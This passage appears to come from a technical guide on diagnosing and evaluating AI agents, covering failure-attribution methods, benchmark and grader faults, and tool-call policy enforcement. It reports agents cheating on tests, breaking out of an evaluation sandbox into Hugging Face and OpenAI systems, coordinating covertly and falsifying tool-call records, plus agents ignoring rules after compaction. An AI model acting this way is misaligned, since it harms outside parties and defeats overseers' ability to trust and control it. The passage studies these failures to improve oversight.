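Other methods use a language model only to read the trace, then examine the model's hidden states, which are the lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text. SOAP, described in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026), needs a collection of failed runs, but nobody has to mark the faulty steps. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so the main patterns in the hidden states mostly describe ordinary steps. SOAP selects some of these patterns and gives a high score to any step that matches them poorly.

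A late step may score highest only because it carries over an earlier mistake. SOAP corrects for this by passing some of a late step's score back to the steps it relied on. It identifies those steps from the model's attention, which shows how strongly one piece of text draws on another. With a 9-billion-parameter model and no access to the correct answer, SOAP found the decisive step in 47.6% of short Who&When runs and 34.5% of long ones. Passing scores back accounted for 8.5 percentage points of the result on short runs, but only about one point on long runs.

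Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues chose SOAP's settings using labelled runs, so the claim that it needs no step labels requires qualification. They used a fifth of each set, which is only about 12 of the long runs. SOAP's results on TraceElephant can't be compared with the full-trace figures above, because they removed the agents' inputs.

*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains on labelled steps instead, using 1,496 failed runs and 1,044 successful ones. It reports beating the strongest competing method on Who&When by 5.7 points on short runs and 9.2 on long ones. It also finds that the hidden states of faulty steps look much like those of other steps, which seems to contradict SOAP. But it compares overall similarity in the model's last layer, which could miss a useful signal in a few directions or in another layer.

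*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, by Zheng, Wu and colleagues (October 2026), looked for such a signal by training linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states, on steps that people had labelled. On the short runs, probes on seven small models found the right step 37% to 48% of the time, while asking the same models directly found it at most 24% of the time. Strengthening the link between the parts of the model that attend to the faulty step and those that write the answer raised the accuracy of the models' own answers to between 22% and 38%.

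Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode the information but don't output it. That is possible, but the probes, unlike the prompted models, were trained on labelled examples. A probe may have learned patterns in the dataset, such as where errors usually occur or what the messages of the agent at fault look like. The probe on a model with half a billion parameters reached 37%, even though a model that small seems unlikely to interpret these runs well.

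They also tested current models by asking them directly. These are the results beside the others on Who&When, in percent:

| Method | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step, no answer supplied | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| CORRECT | 64.3 | 51.6 | 58.6 | 20.7 |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace | 72.2 | 58.7 | 72.4 | 31.0 |
| SOAP | – | 47.6 | – | 34.5 |
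| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

The lower rows are too close to rank. SOAP's figures come from half of each set, and the percentages for the last three models are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long runs, so one long run changes a score by 3.6 percentage points. The choice of judge also affects the results a lot. CORRECT found the step in 21% of long runs in DuoTrace's tests, but in only 3% to 11% when Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues ran it with other models.

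Still, the improvement since GPT-4o is large. On long runs, Zheng and colleagues report scores of 25% to 39% for the commercial models and at most 11% for the small ones asked in the same way. A better model therefore seems to help quite a lot, though the researchers describe the commercial models as only modestly better. The two measures can also differ widely, as with Opus 5, which named the right agent in 82% of long runs and the right step in 36%.

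### Grading every step

Attribution picks out one step, but a developer may want a grade for all of them. The usual tool is a process reward model, trained to score single steps, which is expensive to build because someone has to label the steps. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare two versions of the same model instead, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it. The grade for an action is

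```
grade = β × log(probability after training / probability before training)
```

where β is a constant. If training lowered the probability of an action from 10% to 2%, the logarithm is about −1.6, which suggests a poor action. If training raised it from 10% to 30%, the logarithm is about +1.1. Averaging over the words of a step gives a grade for that step.

Oh and colleagues prove that the grade equals the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the average action in the same situation. The proof assumes training found the best possible policy, which real training doesn't guarantee. The grade also reflects whatever the training rewarded, which may not include keeping every patient in a study. On Who&When, they report a step accuracy close to that of a method trained for attribution. Their method needs both versions of a model and their probabilities, so in practice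 it relies on open models.

### When a failure has several causes

All of these accuracies are calculated on the assumption that each failure has one correct answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) objects that a failure often has several. One expert may think the agents should have searched the web first and blame the step where they wrote code instead. Another may accept the decision to write code and blame a bug in it. A benchmark with one label per run would mark one of these judgments wrong.

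MP-Bench has 289 runs. Three experts independently marked every step they thought contributed to the failure and explained why. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16%, two marked 28%, and only one marked 56%. The benchmark ranks the steps by how many experts marked them and scores a model on how well its ranking matches. A perfect match scores 1, and steps near the top of the ranking count most.

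Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the long runs and 0.79 on the short ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. In et al. conclude that earlier low scores came from the design of the benchmarks, not from the models' lack of ability. That conclusion is too strong, because their measure, unlike step accuracy, gives partial credit, so higher scores are to be expected, and 0.44 is still not a high score.

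The MP-Bench experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so they may have disagreed partly because some were stricter or more careful than others. When the TraceElephant annotators had to choose a single step, their agreement before discussion was 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They still disagreed, but much less than MP-Bench might suggest.

Benchmarks also differ in how they define the cause. TraceElephant defines the decisive step as the point where failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent that was supposed to check it doesn't, TraceElephant attributes the failure to the checker, while Who&When would normally attribute it to the agent that invented the fact. Taken literally, TraceElephant's definition would often point to the end of a run. For example, the hospital agent could still have noticed the missing patients at step 39. The annotators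 avoid this by asking whose job it was to catch the error.

Engineers have reason to identify more than one step, because the invented fact shows where to improve an agent and the missed check shows where to improve the safeguards.

### Correcting the step and running it again

Who&When defines the decisive step as one that, if corrected, would have made the failed run succeed. Its annotators judged this by reading the trace, without rerunning the agent. To test a suspected step, an engineer would restore the state just before it, replace the action with a correct one, and let the agent continue to see whether the run succeeds.

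A single success after a correction proves little, because agents vary from run to run. Suppose the hospital agent, restarted from step 8 with no correction, joined the tables properly in 3 of 10 attempts. One corrected run could then succeed by luck. If 9 of 10 corrected runs succeeded, the evidence would be much stronger. Testing all 40 steps with 10 corrected and 10 uncorrected runs each would take 800 partial runs, while testing a shortlist of eight would take 160.

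The experiment also determines which step is decisive when a run contains two unrelated errors, which the definition leaves open. Suppose the hospital agent had also made an unrelated error at step 35, such as swapping the two predictors' scores. Zhang, Yin and colleagues write that the later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness", which would remove the second error and make step 9 decisive. Jin and colleagues describe the agent as running again from the corrected step. It might then repeat the swap and fail, in which case neither error alone would count as decisive.

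In TraceElephant, Chen and colleagues tested a method that picks out suspect steps from the trace and then checks them by re-running the system from those points. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more correct answers in 220 runs. However, they scored the method against human labels, so a re-run that proved the annotators wrong would have counted as a mistake. Jin and colleagues describe AgenTracer, which instead produces its labels by replaying runs with changes or planting faults in them.

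Someone also has to supply the correct action and recognise a successful result. In software repair, a test can check the result. In the hospital study, nobody knows in advance which predictor is better, so a re-run can show that the join changed the result but not that the new result is right. If the agent has already emailed a collaborator or used up a sample, re-running may not be possible.

### Where attribution is useful now

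The best methods above identify the exact step in 31% to 39% of long runs. A system that repaired these runs unattended would therefore go back to the wrong step more often than to the right one. Going back to too early a step only wastes work, but going back to too late a step leaves the original error in place. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues found that scoring each step separately tends to place the failure too late, which is the more harmful mistake.

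A person can make better use of an uncertain answer. In a 50-step run, a filter like DuoTrace would select 10 steps to read first, with their neighbours for context. If none of them explained the failure, the person could read the whole trace. MP-Bench's experts needed about 31 minutes for each long run, so a shortlist could save time. In and colleagues also found that combining answers from different companies' models ranked the steps better than asking one model several times, so it makes sense to build the list from more than one model.

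These benchmarks mostly contain web questions and software repairs, so the figures may not hold for research tasks, where failures are usually harder to see.

Attribution can also show which part of a system fails most often. In Who&When, all three original methods identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of failure, as the annotators did, even though the methods were often wrong about single runs. But when Wang, Wen and colleagues compiled their episode records, they found that a content filter and the harness had spoiled some of those runs, for which the annotators had often blamed the web-browsing agent. A developer who relied on the tally might have spent weeks improving that agent when the harness also needed fixing.

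## Testing agents: environments, graders and repeated runs

A developer who has found a faulty step and changed the prompt or the harness still has to find out whether the change helped, and one good run doesn't settle that. An evaluation gives the agent tasks whose results someone can check, and counts how often it succeeds. Its main parts are:

- the task, meaning the instructions and any files the agent starts with
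- the environment, usually a sandbox, which is a virtual computer meant to be sealed off from other systems
- the harness around the model
- the budget, a limit on steps, time, text or money
- the grader, which decides whether the result is good enough
- the stored trace

Open frameworks such as Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, provide reusable versions of these parts, so an evaluator can change one, such as the model, and keep the rest fixed.

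### One task from instructions to verdict

The 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks on which Rahman and colleagues tested Scout, come from problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes a task about Pylint, a program that checks Python code. It runs roughly like this:

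1. The evaluator sets up a sandbox with Pylint's code as it stood before its developers fixed the problem.
2. The agent receives the original complaint. A tool that draws diagrams of a program ignores type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The user would like the diagram to show them.
3. The agent reads and edits the code until it stops or runs out of budget.
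4. The grader applies the agent's changes and runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. One set failed on the old code and should now pass. The other set passed before and should still pass.
5. If every test passes, the task counts as solved. The evaluator stores the verdict with the trace.

In this task, step 4 is faulty. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that Pylint's developers chose and the complaint never mentions. An agent that repairs the diagrams using a function with a different name fails with an import error before the tests check any diagram. The score records this as the agent's failure, and only someone who reads the error message can see that the test caused it.

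Evaluators also differ in how they run the same benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch uses only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own computers. It also made major changes to its harness in February 2026, so differences between scores from before and after that month may reflect the harness as well as the model.

### How the harness changes a score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals an agent must work out by playing. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports September 2026 results for one model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations.

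| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

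Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with the effort setting at "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The effort setting made a large difference to its score in one harness and almost none in the other.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines the poor results of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and shows why memory matters so much on this benchmark. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than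 its official score suggests, but ARC Prize's later figures for Astra support the same conclusion.

ARC Prize now reports both figures because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. Mixing the two causes confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9%, from the Provider Adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

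The most useful score for deciding whether to trust an agent with a particular job comes from testing it in the harness that will run the job.

### What each kind of grader gets wrong

A grader can err by rejecting good work, which makes the agent look worse than it is, or by accepting bad work, which makes the agent look better than it is.

| Grader | How it decides | Rejects good work when | Accepts bad work when |
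|---|---|---|---|
| Executable tests | Runs the result | The tests demand details that the task never mentioned | The tests cover only part of the task |
| Reference answer | Compares the result with a stored answer | Another answer is also valid | The agent gets hold of the answer without doing the task |
| Rubric | Awards points for listed criteria | The work succeeds in a way the list doesn't allow for | The fault isn't on the list |
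| Judge model | Reads the result, often with a rubric or a reference answer | The model misreads the work | The work reads well, or the agent misreports what it did |

A rubric for the hospital study might award points for stating each predictor's accuracy, the difference between them and the number of patients. The agent's false report would earn full marks. Requiring the number of patients in the report to match the number in the comparison table would catch the error, but somebody would have to think of adding that criterion.

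OpenAI's audits found many faults in executable tests, even though these look like the safest of the four because they need no opinion about the work. For SWE-bench Verified, the company selected 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow, like the ones for Pylint. In another 18.8%, they were too wide. One task described a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests covered three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

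Those percentages apply only to the tasks that were hard for o3, not to the whole set. But 59.4% of 138 is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If no agent could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been nearly impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task didn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test whether three models from different companies had memorized the tasks. For some tasks, each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement. GPT-5 had access to the solutions during this test and could have revealed some of them, though OpenAI used a second judge model to check for that. OpenAI stopped reporting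 scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

It later withdrew that advice too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for closer inspection. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). They disagreed most about tests that check too little and let incomplete work pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents considered it the main fault in 4.1%.

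The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most about 70 points, so at least about 10 of the 80 points came from broken tasks. Weak tests probably explain some of these points, and cheating may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

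The exact share of broken tasks is uncertain. A separate audit of the whole benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15% to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI's count also includes tasks that are too easy to pass, but OpenAI closely reviewed only the tasks its filter had flagged, so it may have missed others.

### What to do with runs in which the agent cheated

Even with sound tests, an evaluator has to decide how to score an agent that passes them improperly. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, faced this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. To do this, it gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains.

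METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same harness, and the result depended almost entirely on how it counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
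|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. If cheating counts as failure, the result may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly.

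METR's usual rule is the most sensible for someone deciding whether to rely on an agent's results, because a result obtained by cheating is no use to them, whatever the agent could have done instead. However, the rule works only when someone detects the cheating, and METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

METR's post is also not fully independent, because OpenAI had the right to review it before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

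### Why one run is not enough

Suppose an agent succeeds on a task 90% of the time and its runs are independent. The chance that it succeeds in all eight of eight runs is 0.9^8, or 43%, and the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.1^8, or almost 100%. Reporting the best of eight attempts will therefore make the agent look almost perfect, even though a hospital that uses it to run the same analysis every week will probably get a wrong answer within two months.

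The 43% figure is for a single task that the agent solves 90% of the time. An average of 90% over many tasks could also come from an agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth. That agent would pass all eight runs on 90% of the tasks. The two agents need different fixes, and an evaluator can tell them apart only by running each task several times.

A report should also show how much chance could have affected a score. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that, over many repeated experiments, includes the true value about 95% of the time. If an agent succeeds in 18 of 20 runs, a common method (the Wilson interval) gives a range of about 70% to 97%. That range includes 80%, so a score of 90% from 20 runs isn't enough to show that the agent is better than one that scored 80%. With 180 successes in 200 runs, the range narrows to about 85% to 93%.

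This calculation treats every run as a separate piece of evidence. That is wrong when an evaluator runs a few tasks many times and wants to know how the agent would do on new tasks. The uncertainty then has two parts:

```
(standard error)² = B / T + W / (T × r)

B = how much the success rate varies between tasks (variance)
W = how much results vary between runs of one task (average variance)
T = number of tasks
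r = runs per task
```

Suppose an agent's average success rate is 70%, with B = 0.09 and W = 0.12. With 200 runs in total, running 50 tasks four times each gives a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, while running 200 different tasks once each gives 3.2 points. Running each task more times doesn't reduce the B / T term. So an evaluator should use many tasks to estimate general ability, and repeated runs to learn how consistent the agent is.

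### Regression tests after a change

A regression test checks that something that used to work still works. For an agent, it means running a fixed set of tasks before and after a change to the model, prompt, tools or harness. Using the same tasks for both versions largely cancels out differences in difficulty between tasks.

An overall score doesn't show which tasks changed between runs. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks with the old prompt and 84 with the new one, gaining ten tasks and losing six. Only those 16 tasks provide evidence about which prompt is better, since the rest came out the same both times. If the change made no difference and each of the 16 was equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time. The result is weak evidence of an improvement, and the developer should look at the six lost tasks before adopting the new prompt.

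Looking at each task separately can also mislead, because in a large set one may do badly by chance. Suppose an agent solves a task 95% of the time. If nothing has changed, the chance that it succeeds in five or fewer of eight runs is only about 0.6%. But in a set of 100 such tasks, the chance that at least one does this badly is about 44%. It is therefore sensible to rerun a suspicious task before blaming the change.

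The grader has to stay fixed as well. If a developer replaces the judge model and the agent's model at the same time, a change in the score could come from either. Stored traces help because the new judge can grade the old runs without anyone repeating them, provided the traces contain everything the judge needs.

### Grading open-ended research

Regression tests suit tasks with a known right answer, which a new research question doesn't have. *FIRE-Bench*, by Wang and colleagues, works around this by using published findings as reference answers, but a benchmark built this way can't grade new findings.

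Submitting an agent's papers to a conference is another way to test it, but a poor one. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. If each paper had a 25% chance of acceptance, ten submissions would produce at least one acceptance 94% of the time.

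Kirgis and colleagues instead ran "shadow evaluations". They gave an agent the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so it couldn't look up the findings. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in a harness called OpenClaw, had six days for each question, $3,000 of credit for model calls, further credit for computing, and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

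The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the authors gave its papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They objected to its choice of data and experiments and said its conclusions didn't follow from the evidence. The agent had started with ideas close to the authors' own, but dismissed them after testing them on small datasets it had picked by hand or made up, and presented these weak negative results as findings.

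The agent got plenty of criticism. It had to send its drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the same objections as the human authors did later. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats to what it had already written. It gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours of each run and never fundamentally changed its approach afterward, although it finished with more than half of its credit for model calls unspent.

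Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether the OpenClaw harness had caused the failures. Nearly all the same failures appeared. This makes a fault specific to OpenClaw a less likely explanation, but one extra run that changed both the model and the harness is weak evidence about either.

The study's main weakness is its small size, since an agent that wrote acceptable papers half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach because they had spent months on the same question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both biases and plan more tests with newer models. The study is therefore better evidence of how agents fail at research than of how often they fail. Its descriptions of the failures are fairly convincing because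 the AI reviewers, who had no stake in the question, made many of the same complaints.

### When an agent leaves the test environment

Evaluations of dangerous skills need an environment that the agent can't leave. In July 2026, OpenAI's environment failed while the company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to find and use a weakness in a piece of software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, and OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer OpenAI technical report describe how agents got out through a shared internal service and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

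The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and into an account at another, unnamed service. Later they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

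The warning signs began well before the break-in:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission during training | An internal team saw both, but the leaders who handled the July alerts did not know how significant this was |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the shared service during an ExploitGym run | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the evaluation but advised that it needn't stop |
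| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | A second alert led OpenAI to take the service offline and repair it, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | – |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | – |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to OpenAI's research cluster | A third alert led to an investigation, and OpenAI began stopping the runs |
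| 20 July | – | OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in, which Hugging Face had announced on 16 July |

OpenAI noticed the incident 11 days after the agents regained internet access on 8 July, and more than seven weeks after its staff first saw agents behaving this way. These dates come from OpenAI alone. Outside investigators from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research did not examine how well the company detected or responded to the incident.

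The records were much better than the response. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that include the models' reasoning. From these, the investigators worked out that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The data left out a small part of the activity. There was also so much data that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable".

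The agents also tried to falsify the records, and in about 7% of the transcripts they made a tool call show something other than what had happened. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the same name that all the cases they saw were trials that were easy to notice. The agents changed some logs they could reach, but the investigators didn't see them alter the source of the transcripts.

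Faulty tasks played a large part in the incident. The set of 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR also found that many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had impossible tasks. Broken tasks, which spoil scores in coding benchmarks, here gave persistent agents a reason to look for ways to cheat. An evaluator can reduce that risk by removing such tasks, or by letting an agent report that a task is impossible and giving it credit when it is right.

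To prove that it had completed a task, an agent had to submit a piece of data called a flag. The agents soon found a way to produce the right flags without doing the tasks. OpenAI's grader would have accepted these flags because it did not check how the agents had obtained them. But some agents had read the published description of ExploitGym and believed that the grader did check this, so they kept working for days to get around the check they expected.

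OpenAI and METR differ on the motive. OpenAI says a primary motive was to find solutions online, while METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. METR's account is probably more accurate about the attack itself, because its investigators analysed the reasons agents gave for joining, and OpenAI also describes agents that kept attacking after they had the flag.

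The message board also undermined the measurements, because agents with the same task used it to form teams and share what they had found. Their runs were no longer independent, as the calculations for repeated runs assume. Runs can also affect each other without any break-in, for example if one leaves a file in a shared cache and the next reads it. Each run needs a fresh environment that shares nothing writable with the others.

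OpenAI has since built a test of whether a model will go beyond its permitted targets when a task is difficult or impossible. In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, and that Astra never did. The difference is encouraging, but even a score of zero has a margin of error. An agent that misbehaves in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of showing no misbehavior in 100 runs. That rate would still matter at the scale of OpenAI's July evaluation, which launched tens of thousands of agents.

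## Checking an action before it is carried out

An evaluation can show that an agent breaks a rule in 3% of runs, but it can't stop the next violation. That takes a check between the agent's request and the tool. Suppose the harness in the hospital study offers a tool called `join_tables`, which takes the names of two tables and the column to match on. At step 9 the agent asks it to join the laboratory table to the response table by patient number. With a control plane in place, the request goes through six stages:

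1. Interception: the harness holds the request instead of running the tool.
2. Collection of context: the harness gathers the facts that the rules need, such as the arguments of the call, the earlier steps of the run and any approvals people have given.
3. Decision: a policy engine, which is a program that evaluates rules, applies the rules to those facts.
4. Verdict: the engine returns an answer. It may allow the call, deny it, change it (for example, by removing patients' names) or escalate it to a person.
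5. Enforcement: the harness runs the tool, runs the changed request, returns a refusal to the agent, or waits.
6. Record: the system stores the request, the verdict and the rule behind it.

Engineers call the program at stage 3 the policy decision point and the program at stage 5 the policy enforcement point. One decision point can serve many harnesses, but only the enforcement point can stop an action. A forbidden action can still go ahead if the harness never requests a verdict or ignores a "deny". *CATP* (2026), which describes a system for checking the actions of coding agents, therefore tests the two points separately by recording the verdict and then inspecting the files to see whether the harness enforced it.

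The enforcement point must also lie on the only path to the tool. Otherwise, an agent that finds the database password in the project folder can open the database directly when its call to `join_tables` is refused. The simplest remedy is to give the password only to the enforcement point. Common standards don't solve this problem. The Model Context Protocol, which many agents use to reach outside tools, carries the calls but, as Microsoft points out, has no component that decides whether a call should run.

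### Why a rule in the prompt is not enforcement

The easiest way to give an agent a rule is to write it in the prompt. The model receives that rule in the same stream of text as user messages, web pages and tool results, and nothing ensures that it follows the rule.

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured how often an agent disregards such rules. It used τ²-bench, a customer service simulation, with an airline's policy in the agent's prompt. Of the agent's 353 calls that changed something, such as a booking, 234 (66%) broke the policy. Under a more lenient reading of the rule about asking customers for confirmation, the figure was 37%. When a program checked each call against rules drawn from the same policy, 3 of 116 calls (2.6%) broke it. In the retail version, violations fell from 31% to 7%. The agent ran on a fairly small open model with 26 billion parameters, so stronger models may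 break fewer rules.

A model may also lose the rule altogether when the harness compacts the conversation. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested this with nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Each test gave the agent a rule and then a long stretch of routine work, and ended with a request for the forbidden action. A program examined the agent's tool call for a violation. Seven models took each test three times under each condition, which makes 189 runs per row:

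| Condition | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| No rule given | 47% |
| Rule given, full conversation kept | 0% |
| Rule given, conversation compacted | 30% |
| Rule given, conversation compacted, rule put back afterwards | 0% |

The models differed widely. After compaction, GLM-5.1 never broke a rule, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5 did so in 59% of runs.

Chen's follow-up tests make it fairly clear that the missing rule, not the length of the conversation, caused the violations. GLM-5.1 obeyed the rule throughout an uncompacted conversation of 5,900 tokens. Given a summary without the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time, and it obeyed again when Chen restored the rule to the same summary. Which model wrote the summary mattered more than which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's.

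After compaction, violations of rules specific to one organisation rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not deleting a production database. A limit on how many patients a join may lose would probably count as an organisation-specific rule. Violations didn't rise at all when the rule was in the system message, which some harnesses leave out of compaction, but rose by 50 points when the same rule was in a user's message.

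Every test ended with a request for the forbidden action, and Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, so the 30% doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. In a separate test, summaries of up to 300 words led to violations in 7% of runs, and summaries of up to 15 words in 28%. Chen also argues that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, since DeepSeek took the forbidden action in 59% of runs after compaction and 37% when no rule was stated. The difference is six runs out of 27, which could easily be chance.

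Putting the rule back after each compaction took about 47 tokens, and in a further test agents still completed 99% of the actions that the rules allowed. Any harness that compacts conversations should probably restore its rules this way. But this only keeps the rule in the model's context, whereas a policy engine outside the model applies the rule whatever the conversation contains.

### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

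Microsoft (2026) announced the Agent Control Specification (ACS) on 2 June 2026, an open specification, with software, for calling a policy engine at set points in an agent's work. ACS belongs to the Agent Governance Toolkit, which Microsoft (2026) presented in April and which also covers agents' identities and an emergency stop. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* describes ACS as the decision point and the host, meaning the harness, as the enforcement point. A manifest file lists the tools and names the policy that applies at each stage.

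There are eight such stages. The checks in the last column are invented for the hospital study:

| Point | When the harness asks for a verdict | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Before the session starts | The agent has the approved study plan |
| `input` | When the user's request is ready | The request names both predictors |
| `pre_model_call` | Before the model receives a prompt | The prompt contains no patients' names |
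| `post_model_call` | After the model replies, before the harness acts on it | The reply contains no patients' names |
| `pre_tool_call` | Before a tool runs | The join will keep enough patients |
| `post_tool_call` | Before a tool's result goes back to the agent | The result covers the expected patients |
| `output` | Before the final answer leaves the agent | The report states the number of patients |
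| `agent_shutdown` | Before the session closes | The trace is complete |

At each point the harness sends a snapshot of the run, and ACS turns it into a standard input for the policy. Microsoft describes five parts:

- the name of the point
- the policy target, which is the item under examination, such as the arguments of a tool call
- the snapshot itself, with whatever the harness knows about earlier calls, approvals and the sensitivity of the data
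- annotations, which are findings from classifiers, judge models or outside services
- details of the tool, such as the level of confidential data it may receive

Annotations let a fixed rule use a judge model's output, for example by denying any message that the judge labels confidential. The rule always returns the same result for the same label, but the label may be wrong.

The policy returns one of five verdicts, which Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* defines as follows:

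| Verdict | What the harness must do |
|---|---|
| `allow` | Go ahead |
| `warn` | Go ahead, if it chooses, and record or show a warning |
| `deny` | Block the action |
| `escalate` | Send the action for approval, or block it if no approver is available |
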